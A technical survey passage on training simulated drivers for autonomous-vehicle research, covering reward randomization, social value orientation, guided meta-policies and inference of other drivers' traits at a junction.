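*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players do best by cooperating but usually learn not to. The simplest is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 4, and if both choose the hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets 3 and the other gets, say, −10. That risk pushes most learners towards the hare. Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, ends with both hunting the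 stag. The limit is 16% for these payoffs, and 2% if the −10 is changed to −100.

With the larger loss, ten training attempts, each starting from a new random policy, have at most an 18% chance of finding the stag strategy. Tang and colleagues instead drew the four payoffs at random, trained the players on the altered game, and tried the resulting policies in the original one. With this method, each attempt has at least a 40% chance of success, so ten attempts have a more than 99% chance. In many of the altered games, hunting the stag is the better choice, so training leads directly to it.

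Yielding at a junction is similar. In the worked example, a selfish driver earns less reward by yielding than by passing, so training removes yielding even if random exploration occasionally produces it. With β = 1, the driver earns more by yielding, so training reinforces it.

The effect was also large in one version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues removed the penalty for losing mass and trained several pairs of players on the same reward from different random seeds. The best pair cooperated to catch prey an average of 0.007 times per episode, compared with 2.3 times for players who shared their rewards and got no bonus for eating each other. The gap was much smaller in the standard game, which includes the penalty. The best pair trained on the unchanged reward cooperated 1.9 times per episode, compared with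 2.3 times for players who shared their rewards and got half the usual bonus for eating each other.

This method needs a separate training run for every reward, and researchers have to choose in advance which events the reward can depend on. Tang and colleagues tried to avoid the separate runs by training one network that received the reward weights as an input, but training was unstable and the network behaved almost identically whatever the weights. This approach worked better in later systems, including Lee and colleagues' meta-policy and the network behind BehaviorBench's three driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the BehaviorBench network as producing a "continuous family of driving styles".

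Even when such a network works, equal changes in a weight need not produce equal changes in driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) checked this for a policy trained with randomised penalties. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Pairs of cars that both had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs on the road but 8% of collisions. Drawing weights uniformly can therefore produce many nearly identical drivers and a few unusual ones.

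### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure a preference much like β under the name *social value orientation*. They express it as an angle φ, and Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it to define what a driver maximises:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the reward by cos φ changes its scale but not which action is best. This gives Lee and colleagues' formula with β = tan φ. An egoistic driver (0°) has β = 0, a prosocial driver (45°) has β = 1, and a competitive driver (−45°), who wants to do better than the other driver, has β = −1. The training range for β, from −1 to 3, therefore runs from competitive to strongly altruistic (about 72°).

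The angle is useful because psychologists have measured it in people. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies that classed about 40% of people as individualistic and 50% as prosocial. In the worked example, the individualistic group would pass and the prosocial group would yield. But these figures come from experiments on how people divide rewards, and the same person may behave differently at a junction.

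*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the angle to train populations of simulated cars. In their version, a driver weighs its own reward against the average reward of all vehicles within a set radius. Cars can therefore help or obstruct one another, whereas β affects only how they treat the ego. The scale runs from altruistic at 90° to what Peng, Li and colleagues call "sadistic" at −90°.

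It is hard to decide how common each angle should be. In a simple roundabout, the cars' success rate peaked at one angle, but searching for the best value by hand took a lot of work. Peng, Li and colleagues therefore had the algorithm learn a distribution of angles that maximised the average reward of all vehicles. This goal is sensible for simulating traffic that flows well, but it could be counterproductive for training an ego because it would tend to remove the obstructive drivers the ego needs to practise with.

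### Separate populations and distances between policies

Another approach is to train many policies separately on the same reward, relying on chance to make them different. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show how this can fail in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook soup together. In a kitchen where tomato soup took more steps than onion soup, every policy learned to make only onion soup. An agent trained with these policies ignored a partner who was collecting tomatoes and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Separately trained selfish drivers would have the same limitation, because they might develop different habits but none would have a reason to give way at its own expense.

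Yu and colleagues solved this by giving the partner a hidden, random reward. Human participants found the resulting agent more helpful than agents trained with ordinary populations. Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward under which it is a best response. The proof covers only partners who behave consistently and do not adapt. It also allows any reward function, so it does not guarantee the same result for a family of rewards with one adjustable number. In practice, they drew random weights for a list of game events. Many of the draws led to nearly the same policy, so they had to train the policies and then filter out duplicates.

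Researchers can also reward policies directly for being different, but they need a good measure of difference. Fu and colleagues compared routes across a small grid. To a person, two routes that zigzag along the diagonal look alike, while one that follows the edge looks different. One measure based on actions rated the two diagonal routes as four times as different from each other as a diagonal route was from the edge route. A measure based on the distance between the positions visited ranked these differences as a person would.

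The number of comparisons also grows quickly if every policy has to differ from every other. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Fu and colleagues reduce this burden by training policies one after another, each different from those before it, but the policies then can't be trained in parallel.

*MAPLE* (2026) applies a distance-based reward to driving. It compares simulated drivers on measures such as average acceleration, the shortest time to a collision and how well they keep to the centre of the lane, and gives a higher reward when these differ more. The designers' choice of measures determines what counts as variety, so a set of drivers could score well by differing in acceleration and lane position even if none of them ever gave way. The preference reward avoids this problem by varying what matters most in a merge, but it leaves out most other differences between drivers.

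### What a single β cannot express

A driver with a fixed β has the same attitude to the ego throughout an episode. Schwarting and colleagues tested how well a constant orientation describes real drivers, using 92 merges recorded on a US highway. Their baseline model treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as selfish but reacting to each other reduced the squared error in their predicted positions by 5%. Choosing the best constant orientation for each interaction reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the orientation as the merge unfolded reduced it by 25%. A constant orientation therefore gives most of the improvement, but it can't represent a driver whose attitude changes during a merge, such as one in the recordings who at first refused to make room, then dropped back to let the other car in, and finally closed the gap again.

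A single number also cannot separate recklessness from hostility. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, point out that a one-dimensional orientation cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's. In Lee and colleagues' reward, drivers always receive the full penalty for their own crashes. The only drivers who lose little reward by hitting the ego are therefore those rewarded for its misfortune.

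Tian and colleagues add a second parameter, which sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with completing the manoeuvre. Lowering it produces a driver who is reckless but not hostile to the ego. BehaviorBench's aggressive drivers, whose collision penalty is a tenth of the normal one, are reckless in this sense. Tian and colleagues also object that drivers cannot take another car's progress towards its goal into account, because they rarely know where it is going. This hardly matters at Lee and colleagues' junction, where the ego always turns the same way, but it would matter at a crossroads.

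Many mistakes come from inattention or misperception rather than preferences. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* notes that game-theoretic models of merging assume that people rationally maximise their reward. Lee and colleagues train their social vehicles to do this, and give them the exact position and speed of every car. A considerate driver who looks at a phone for two seconds will fail to yield, then look up and brake hard. A constant β cannot produce that sequence or make a driver mistake a 4 m gap for a 6 m one. To simulate such errors, researchers would have to delay or distort what the driver observes.

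β also doesn't affect where a car goes. Lee and colleagues' social vehicles all follow fixed, straight paths, so the ego never meets a driver who unexpectedly turns into the side road. By contrast, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) shows three simulations that begin from the same scene, in which one car stops at a yellow light in the first run but drives through it in the other two, and another car turns right in only one run.

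Local customs are harder still to represent. Liu and colleagues note that people and cultures define driver traits differently, so the line between "aggressive" and "conservative" may differ from place to place. Some customs also link the behaviour of several drivers. For example, where each car on the main road lets in one waiting vehicle, a driver's decision depends on what the car ahead has just done. Lee and colleagues draw each vehicle's β at random, which produces a mix of obliging and obstructive drivers but gives them no shared rule to follow.

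## Training one meta-policy for many driving styles

To give every social vehicle its own β, the simulator needs a driving policy for any value between −1 and 3. Training a separate network for every 0.1 step in β would take 41 networks, and each would have to learn from scratch how to follow another car and notice when the ego is about to pull out. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes this drawback as "having to learn similar behaviors twice".

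Lee and colleagues instead train a single network, which they call a *meta-policy*, that takes β as an input and drives accordingly. It learns the common skills once and needs no further training for a new value of β. This saves more training as the number of adjustable weights grows. The BehaviorBench network of Distelzweig and colleagues has ten, so covering every combination of just two settings per weight would take 1,024 separate networks.

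*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated robots. With the same amount of experience, its single network outperformed ensembles of 200 networks and had up to 99% fewer parameters. However, in three computer games, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that a network with adjustable preferences covered a wider range of behaviour but tended to score lower than an ordinary PPO agent.

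### What "meta" means here

In machine learning, "meta" usually refers to learning how to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that practises in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn its way around a new one. *Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of learning to a car that has to change lanes in places with different driving habits.

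Lee and colleagues' meta-policy does no such learning, because the simulator gives it a β and its network doesn't change after that. By the definitions in *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of robot tasks, this is multi-task learning, in which a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives a code $z$ (here β) for the current task.

Beck and colleagues point out that a multi-task policy can handle a new task only if the task's code is informative enough. If the codes for five driving styles were the letters A to E, the network would have no basis for driving in a sixth style. Because the code β is a number, the network can treat −0.5 as a style between those at −1 and 0.

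The ego has to adapt to drivers whose β it doesn't know, so its policy is closer to meta-learning in the usual sense, even though it isn't called a meta-policy.

### Why direct training failed

Lee and colleagues found that training a policy on the whole range of β at once "fails to yield rational aggressive behaviors". By "rational" they mean that a driver's actions fit its preference, so it tends to pass when β is low and yield when β is high. They do not explain the failure, but research on similar networks suggests possible causes.

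One possible explanation is that the two parts of the reward conflict. Ambadkar and colleagues found that in 36 to 53% of training steps, the change that would have improved one objective would have worsened another. Adding the objectives together before the update, as Lee and colleagues do, cancelled 60 to 65% of the total advantage. In a crash at β = −1, the two parts cancel completely, so the driver's total reward is zero. But this conflict can't be the whole explanation, because a policy trained only for β = −1 has the same cancellation in its reward, and Lee and colleagues used such a policy as their model of an aggressive driver.

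The differences in scale between drivers are a more likely cause. In the earlier worked example, where a driver can pass, yield or crash, the best and worst outcomes differ by 7.1 when β is 3 but by only 0.9 when β is −1. PPO adjusts the network in proportion to the advantage, so the most obliging drivers influence it about eight times as much as the most obstructive ones.

The imbalance may be worse in the value network, which predicts the expected returns that PPO uses to calculate advantages. This network usually learns by minimising squared errors. An error of a tenth of the spread therefore counts about 60 times as much at β = 3 as at β = −1, so training does little to correct errors at the aggressive end. *SkillX* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that play football, warns that fitting one value network to several skills can bias the advantages. Its system has a separate value output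 for each skill.

Putting the rewards on a similar scale might also help. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) recommends limiting the size of style rewards so that nearby settings lead to comparable returns. For the social vehicles, the cosine and sine weights of social value orientation could replace the weights 1 and β. This would leave every driver's best choice unchanged and reduce the eightfold difference in the worked example to about 3.5-fold. Lee and colleagues instead trained a good example of each of several styles, then had the meta-policy imitate them.

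### A competent ego has to come first

Social drivers can't learn to yield or obstruct unless the ego already drives sensibly, because part of their reward depends on how the ego does. In the worked example, yielding costs the driver 0.3 and gains the ego 0.6, but only if the ego uses the gap. Suppose that it does so with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps waiting. Yielding is then worthwhile only if

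$$0.6\,q\,\beta > 0.3, \quad\text{or}\quad \beta > \frac{0.5}{q}.$$

When a barely trained ego uses one gap in five, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so even a driver with β = 2 learns to keep going. Obstructive drivers have a similar problem, since they have nothing to obstruct if the ego never pulls out.

Lee and colleagues thought it would be hard to write rules for a suitable ego, so they trained one in IDM traffic with the method of Liu and colleagues. This training took 10 million steps in the original work. They then trained the social drivers in scenes with this ego.

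A weakness of this solution is that the social drivers learn to help or hinder an ego with the habits the first ego learned from IDM cars. If the first ego tends to go as soon as a car slows down, the social drivers get little practice with an ego that creeps forward to test them, and their reactions to such an ego may not fit their β.

### Stage one: five guiding policies

In the first stage, Lee and colleagues train five *guiding policies*, for β = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They train each one with PPO to maximise the discounted sum of the preference reward for its fixed β. Each new social vehicle is randomly assigned one of the five values with equal probability, so obstructive drivers train alongside obliging ones.

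The network represents the scene as a graph. Each vehicle is a node with its position, speed and β (the ego has a zero in place of β), and connections run from all the other vehicles to the one choosing an action. A *graph neural network* applies the same calculation to each connection and combines the results, so it can handle any number of cars.

The result goes into a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a network that updates a memory at every step. The memory lets the policy account for how the scene has developed, for example whether the ego has been creeping forward. One set of final layers turns the GRU's output into a probability for each of the three target speeds, and another predicts the return.

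All five guiding policies share the graph network and the GRU, but each has its own final layers. Sharing makes training more efficient because the five policies need much the same representation of the scene. Because the final layers are separate, the large rewards of obliging drivers can't directly alter the layers that set an obstructive driver's speed. The meta-policy has one set of final layers for all styles, which take the driver's own β and the GRU's output as input.

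### Stage two: imitation near the guided values

In the second stage, each new social vehicle is given a β drawn uniformly from the whole range between −1 and 3. The meta-policy is trained with PPO on the reward for that β. If β is within 0.1 of a guided value, the meta-policy is also penalised for choosing speeds with different probabilities from the guiding policy.

The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a guiding policy with probabilities $P(a)$ and a meta-policy with probabilities $Q(a)$, it is

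$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the guiding policy for β = −1 chooses stop, creep and go with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, while the meta-policy chooses them with probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The divergence is

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.20} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.50} = -0.09 - 0.07 + 0.53 = 0.37.$$

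The guiding policy's probabilities weight the terms of this sum, so the penalty is greatest when the meta-policy rarely does what the guiding policy does often. If the meta-policy stopped 98% of the time and chose each of the other speeds 1% of the time, the divergence would be about 4.

The full loss, which training minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + w \sum_{\bar\beta} \mathbb{1}\left(|\bar\beta - \beta| \le d\right) D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^*_{\bar\beta}(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o, \beta)\right).$$

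The sum runs over the five guided values $\bar\beta$. In each term, $\pi^*_{\bar\beta}$ is the guiding policy, $\pi$ is the meta-policy and $o$ is the driver's observation. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues set the guide distance $d$ to 0.1 and the weight $w$ to 0.01, so the divergence of 0.37 in the example adds only 0.0037 to the loss.

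*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar combination of reward and imitation. The imitation is meant to give the student a helpful extra signal during training without forcing it to end up with the teacher's policy. The meta-policy can likewise depart from a guiding policy if a different action earns enough additional reward.

Most of the time there is nothing to imitate. The windows around 0, 1 and 2 are each 0.2 wide, and those around −1 and 3 are only 0.1 wide because they lie at the ends of the range. The share of samples with guidance is therefore

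$$\frac{0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1}{4} = \frac{0.8}{4} = 20\%.$$

Only 2.5% of samples involve the most aggressive guiding policy. For the 80% of β values without guidance, the meta-policy learns from the reward alone, though what the network has learned at neighbouring values helps. A later version in *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) uses more guiding policies and a wider guide distance so that every sample has guidance.

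Even a narrow window can guide the meta-policy toward the wrong action. In the worked example, a driver with β = −0.92 is just above the threshold for yielding to an ego already in its path, but the guiding policy for −1 keeps going. The error reduces reward only slightly, because the two actions earn nearly the same reward this close to the threshold, but it makes a collision more likely.

### Social drivers with and without guidance

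Lee and colleagues compared their meta-policy with one trained without the imitation penalty. They first measured how far each differed from policies trained for a single β, using β values 0.5 apart and 100,000 samples. The meta-policy trained with the penalty stayed close to these reference policies. The one trained without it diverged more as β fell, so the gap was largest for aggressive drivers.

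Training explicitly encouraged agreement at whole-number values of β, so the values in between, such as −0.5, are a better test. The meta-policy had no guiding policy to imitate at those values, yet it behaved similarly to the reference policies, which shows that it learned more than five separate styles.

A policy can differ from a reference policy and still be equally good, so Lee and colleagues also measured reward, using 3 million samples for each method. The guided meta-policy earned more reward, especially at aggressive settings, so the unguided network had not just found a different but equally rewarding way to drive aggressively.

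They then looked at the speeds the social vehicles chose as the ego tried to merge. With guidance, vehicles with a low β prioritised passing and those with a high β yielded. Without guidance, the speeds did not consistently match β.

This kind of check is necessary because a network can get a good average score without using its preference input. In the game *Snake*, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that an agent with no such input beat an adjustable one on two standard measures. They propose using the rank correlation between each preference weight and the matching reward, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings more of that reward and negative if it tends to bring less. Their adjustable agent scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the three objectives in *Tetris*, but in *Snake* it scored 0.96 on one objective and −0.66 on another. For social vehicles, the equivalent would be the correlation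 between β and the ego's reward over many episodes. This would test the link more broadly than Lee and colleagues did when they compared speeds in a single merging situation.

The final ego also coped better with unfamiliar drivers when it was trained among guided social vehicles than among unguided ones. Lee and colleagues compared guidance only with no guidance, so other remedies might work as well. Ambadkar and colleagues obtained varied behaviour without guiding policies by making two changes to PPO. They clipped each objective's update separately before combining the updates, and they added a term that makes the difference between two styles' actions match the difference between their preferences. When they removed either change, their simulated humanoid learned the same trade-off for every preference.

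Distelzweig and colleagues also trained their BehaviorBench network without guiding policies. But none of its three styles rewards a driver for another car's failure, so the network's success doesn't show that unguided training would work for drivers with a negative β.

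## Training the ego vehicle against mixed traffic

Lee and colleagues built the meta-policy to supply traffic for training a better ego vehicle. They first trained an ego vehicle in IDM traffic, then the five guiding policies, and then the meta-policy. In the fourth step, they trained a final ego vehicle in traffic controlled by either IDM or the meta-policy, chosen at random with equal probability.

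The final ego trains with PPO on 10 million samples, or about 12 days of driving at ten decisions a second. IDM still controls half of the traffic, so the ego keeps training with the drivers that earlier methods could handle.

The meta-policy stays fixed during step four, so its drivers, which learned to help or obstruct the first ego, cannot adapt to the final one. The final ego could therefore learn to exploit patterns in their behaviour, just as earlier policies exploited those of IDM cars. But these patterns vary with β, so a single strategy is less likely to work on every driver.

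### What the ego's objective rewards

Lee and colleagues define the best ego policy as

$$\pi_E^* = \arg\max_{\pi_E} \sum_{\pi_S \in \Pi_S} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

The expression after the first sum is the ego's expected discounted return among drivers who follow the social policy $\pi_S$. The formula adds these returns over the set $\Pi_S$ of all feasible social policies. In practice, training covers only IDM and the styles of the meta-policy, and each counts in proportion to how often the simulator produces it.

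A high total doesn't guarantee good results with every kind of driver. Suppose that 5% of episodes involve a hostile driver, and compare two invented policies:

| | Return with ordinary drivers | Return with a hostile driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.3 | −2 (always crashes) | 2.1 |
| Cautious | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The bold policy crashes every time it meets a hostile driver, yet it scores higher on the objective unless hostile drivers appear in more than 12% of episodes. In Lee and colleagues' training traffic, a quarter of the meta-policy's drivers have a negative β, and these make up about an eighth of all social vehicles. Only about one vehicle in 80 is a meta-policy driver with a β below −0.9, although IDM's aggressive drivers also refuse to yield. Maximising the lowest return instead of the sum would favour the cautious policy whatever the proportion of hostile drivers,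 and adversarial training has a goal of this kind.

Training for the average can also discourage adaptation. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a paper on cooperation between artificial agents, warns that a single policy trained to fit all partners may settle into a static compromise. At the junction, the ego vehicle could creep out the same way whoever is coming.

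### The value of knowing who will yield

Suppose half of all drivers yield, a car arrives every two seconds, and the ego vehicle has one lane to cross. Completing the turn gives a reward of 2.5, a collision gives −2, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the ego can't tell which drivers will yield, pulling out earns an average of 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.25. If it can, it waits to pull out in front of the first driver who will yield, which earns an average of 2.1 after discounting for the wait.

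Since β is hidden, the ego has to judge from each car's movements whether its driver will yield. A policy with memory could learn to do this from rewards alone, but Lee and colleagues note that it would need many samples. The reward for a successful turn doesn't show which earlier movements revealed the driver's traits. Lee and colleagues therefore give the ego a separate network to estimate those traits, based on earlier research on the same junction.

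### Learning from labelled drivers

Ma and colleagues used labels from their simulator to train a network to classify each driver as conservative or aggressive from the car's past movements. The driving policy received the true labels during training and the network's predictions during testing.

Sharing part of the network between the policy and the classifier worked less well than keeping them separate, probably because the two tasks required conflicting changes to the shared part. With separate networks, the best version completed 30% of its turns. In most of the other episodes, the ego was still waiting at the end because the traffic was too dense for a safe turn.

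Liu and colleagues object that most recordings of real traffic have no trait labels, and that a policy trained with perfect labels has no practice in dealing with wrong ones. When they reproduced the method with a classifier that was 96% accurate, the classifier and the policy each did well separately, but the success rate dropped significantly when the two were combined. If the classifier labels ten drivers in an episode and its errors are independent, it gets at least one of them wrong in about a third of episodes.

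### Learning traits without labels

Liu and colleagues instead use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The first network, the encoder, takes in a car's trajectory as a sequence of two measurements, the distance travelled since the start of the recording and the distance to the car in front. It outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a probability distribution over two numbers, and a random draw $z$ from this distribution is the trait estimate. The second network, the decoder, uses $z$ to rebuild the trajectory one step at a time.

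Two numbers can't store a whole trajectory, so they have to capture whatever helps most in rebuilding it. The decoder receives the same $z$ at every step, which favours lasting properties such as the driver's usual speed and gap. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2.$$

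The first term of the loss pulls the trait distribution towards a standard normal distribution, and the second is the distance between the recorded trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The first term's weight λ is only 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a mean of (3, 0) and a spread of 0.1 in both directions, the KL divergence is about 8, which adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the loss. The loss therefore depends far more on accurate reconstruction than on the shape of the distribution.

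The encoder and decoder were trained on two thirds of about 696,000 trajectories of IDM cars. A simple classifier using only $z$ separated the two driver types with 98% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached only 60% with traits from an earlier method by Morton and Kochenderfer. That method reconstructs a driver's actions from the current situation alone, so its encoder mainly captured short-term features such as acceleration.

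Liu and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the driving policy with its estimates as inputs, so the policy learned from the same imperfect estimates it would receive in testing. Its success rate was on average only 2% below that of a policy given the true labels, and higher than that of a policy with no trait information. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to noise in the estimates and to ambiguous drivers, such as those whose gap falls between the two types' usual ranges.

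Lee and colleagues use the same kind of encoder, also trained in advance, because training it together with the policy would keep changing what the policy's inputs mean. Their dataset is larger and includes cars driven by learned policies as well as by IDM.

### From observed positions to a decision

Suppose the encoder reads two seconds of driving at a time as a car approaches the junction in Liu and colleagues' simulator. In those two seconds, the car travels 4.8 m and stays about 0.6 m behind the car in front. An aggressive driver would typically travel 6 m and keep a gap of about 0.4 m.

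The encoder turns these 20 pairs of measurements into two numbers, say (0.7, 1.2). The numbers have no fixed meaning, such as "will yield", but during its own training the policy learned that pulling out in front of cars with similar numbers usually succeeds.

For each of the other cars, the policy combines the two trait numbers with that car's position and the ego's position and velocity, eight numbers in all. An *attention* module then gives more weight to the cars most relevant to the decision. Removing this module lowered the success rate by 3% to 14%. A GRU combines the weighted information with its memory of earlier steps, and the policy outputs a probability for each of the three target speeds.

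If the approaching car seems aggressive, the policy should give stopping the highest probability, and the ego waits. If the car seems conservative and is far enough away, the ego goes. The encoder then processes the next stretch of driving and updates its estimates for cars in any lane the ego has not yet crossed. In one episode that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the ego waited until a conservative driver approached, cut in front of that car, and did the same in the second lane.

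### Intentions and influence

Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), who also developed the guided meta-policy, do use labels in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*. Their method separates a driver's trait from their intention in a particular encounter. In their simulator, conservative drivers yield 90% of the time and aggressive drivers 10%. The ego vehicle has to turn left at a four-way intersection with pedestrians, where cross traffic has no stop sign. Estimating both trait and intention raised the share of completed turns by 76.9% relative to the same learning method without these estimates.

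Li and colleagues also estimate how much the ego can influence each car. One network predicts the car's path with the ego present, and another predicts it as if the ego were absent. The squared distance between the two paths is the car's *interactivity score*. A car whose aggressive driver has stopped for a pedestrian gets a low score because it will stay where it is whether or not the ego is there, so the ego can turn in front of it without negotiating.

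The training traffic had equal numbers of aggressive and conservative drivers. In tests where 70% or 90% of drivers were aggressive, the trait and intention estimates still gave a large improvement. However, these tests changed only the proportions, and every driver still belonged to a category that the network had learned to recognise.

Li and colleagues got their best results by giving the policy true labels during training, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. True labels probably worked better in Li and colleagues' experiments because the alternative used estimates from a network that was still learning, so the policy spent much of its training with unreliable information. Liu and colleagues finished training their encoder first, which gave the policy imperfect but stable estimates.

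### Updating beliefs during an encounter

Some newer planners keep an explicit probability for each type of driver. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the ego starts with a list of possible values for the other driver's hidden parameter. After each step, it multiplies each value's probability by how well that value predicted the other car's latest acceleration, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

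For example, suppose the ego models a yielding driver as braking at 1 m/s² on average and any other driver as holding their speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in both cases. It initially assigns each type a probability of 50%. If the other car brakes at 0.6 m/s², the probability that its driver is yielding rises to 60%. After five such observations, it reaches 88%.

The ego can also act to get better evidence about another driver, for example by creeping forward to see how a slow car responds. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), it makes small probing movements and uses the other driver's response to judge whether they are aggressive, neutral or cooperative. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the ego likewise updates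 its estimate of a driver's style from their reactions to its moves.

Camera images can help predict another vehicle's route before it has moved far. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes an intersection where cars may turn left or go straight, while trucks only go straight. A VAE that also receives images can identify a truck and infer early that it will go straight, which helps the ego vehicle avoid unnecessary steering. Inferring the route from the vehicle type would mislead the ego vehicle at a junction where trucks turn.

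### Adapting to new traffic from experience

The encoder in Liu and colleagues' system judges one driver within seconds. Meta-reinforcement learning works on a longer timescale, in which a policy gathers experience in new traffic and then adjusts to it. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for lane changes on a simulated highway, where the mix of aggressive, normal and conservative drivers varied:

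- **PEARL** compresses recent experience into a code and gives it to the policy as an input.
- **MAML** learns starting weights from which a few training updates should produce a good policy.
- **Fine-tuning** simply continues ordinary training in the new traffic.

The table gives the crash rates in new traffic after different amounts of experience. One trajectory is at most 200 steps of driving.

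| Trajectories collected | PEARL | MAML | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 32.6% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 34.5% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 31.8% | 47.6% |

PEARL adapts best by far, but it starts with the highest crash rate. If each row gives the crash rate for the next trajectory the ego vehicle drives, collecting all ten trajectories would involve 1.6 to 1.8 crashes on average, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. The ego vehicle also meets each driver only once at the T-intersection, so it could learn about local habits this way but not about the driver now approaching.

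In *Reading the Road*, Kleiman and Adams treat each driving partner as a separate meta-learning task. Their model adapts to unfamiliar driving styles after a few updates.

Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, had more success with a method based on MAML. They simulated a highway merge with nine vehicles and varied how strongly the other drivers wanted to keep their speed. The policy started from the learned weights and came close to the best available result within about ten updates. In 5,000 tests, the ego vehicle had no collisions, compared with six when adaptation started from a policy trained for a different set of drivers.

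Yan and colleagues may have got a better result with MAML partly because their tasks differ in the drivers' rewards, which MAML's updates use directly. Zhang and colleagues kept the ego's reward the same and changed only how the traffic behaved, and they suggest that MAML is not sensitive to such changes. But all nine vehicles in Yan and colleagues' simulation share one network, so the other drivers adapt along with the ego, which strangers on a real road would not do.

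### Drivers outside the encoder's experience

An encoder can fail with an unfamiliar driver in two ways. In the first, the driver moves like a familiar type but reacts differently. The slow driver who is looking for an address may keep the same speed and gap as a conservative IDM driver, so the encoder produces the same two numbers for both. It cannot learn to separate them from such trajectories, because the difference appears only when the ego pulls out. Liu and colleagues recorded their training trajectories without an ego in the scene, so their encoder never learned from reactions to one.

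In the second case, the driver's motion matches nothing in the training data. The encoder still outputs two numbers, and the policy uses them as usual. *CooT* (2025), which studies cooperative games, describes a similar weakness in methods that match each new partner to one from training. A planner with a fixed list of driver types has the same difficulty because the probabilities it assigns to those types must add up to 1. In the braking example, a driver who slows at 0.6 m/s² while reading street signs, without intending to yield, fits neither type. After ten observations, the ego would still assign a 98% probability to the car yielding.

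Mistaken estimates of other drivers' traits directly affect how the ego vehicle drives. When Li and colleagues randomly switched half of the "aggressive" estimates to "conservative", collisions increased. Switching in the other direction reduced collisions but caused more timeouts. They also found that, even without any switching, wrong estimates of drivers' traits and intentions, together with inaccurate predictions of their paths, caused most collisions.

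Lee and colleagues widened the range of behaviour familiar to the encoder by adding learned drivers to its data, but they did not test how much this helped separately from the more varied traffic used to train the policy. Real traffic also varies in ways that their junction doesn't. *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching* (2026) reports that neither an ordinary autoencoder nor a type of VAE produced useful driver profiles from real recordings. The encodings mostly captured the manoeuvre, so different trajectories by the same driver did not get similar encodings. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, every car on the main road drives straight ahead, so the driver's style is one of the few things an encoder can learn.

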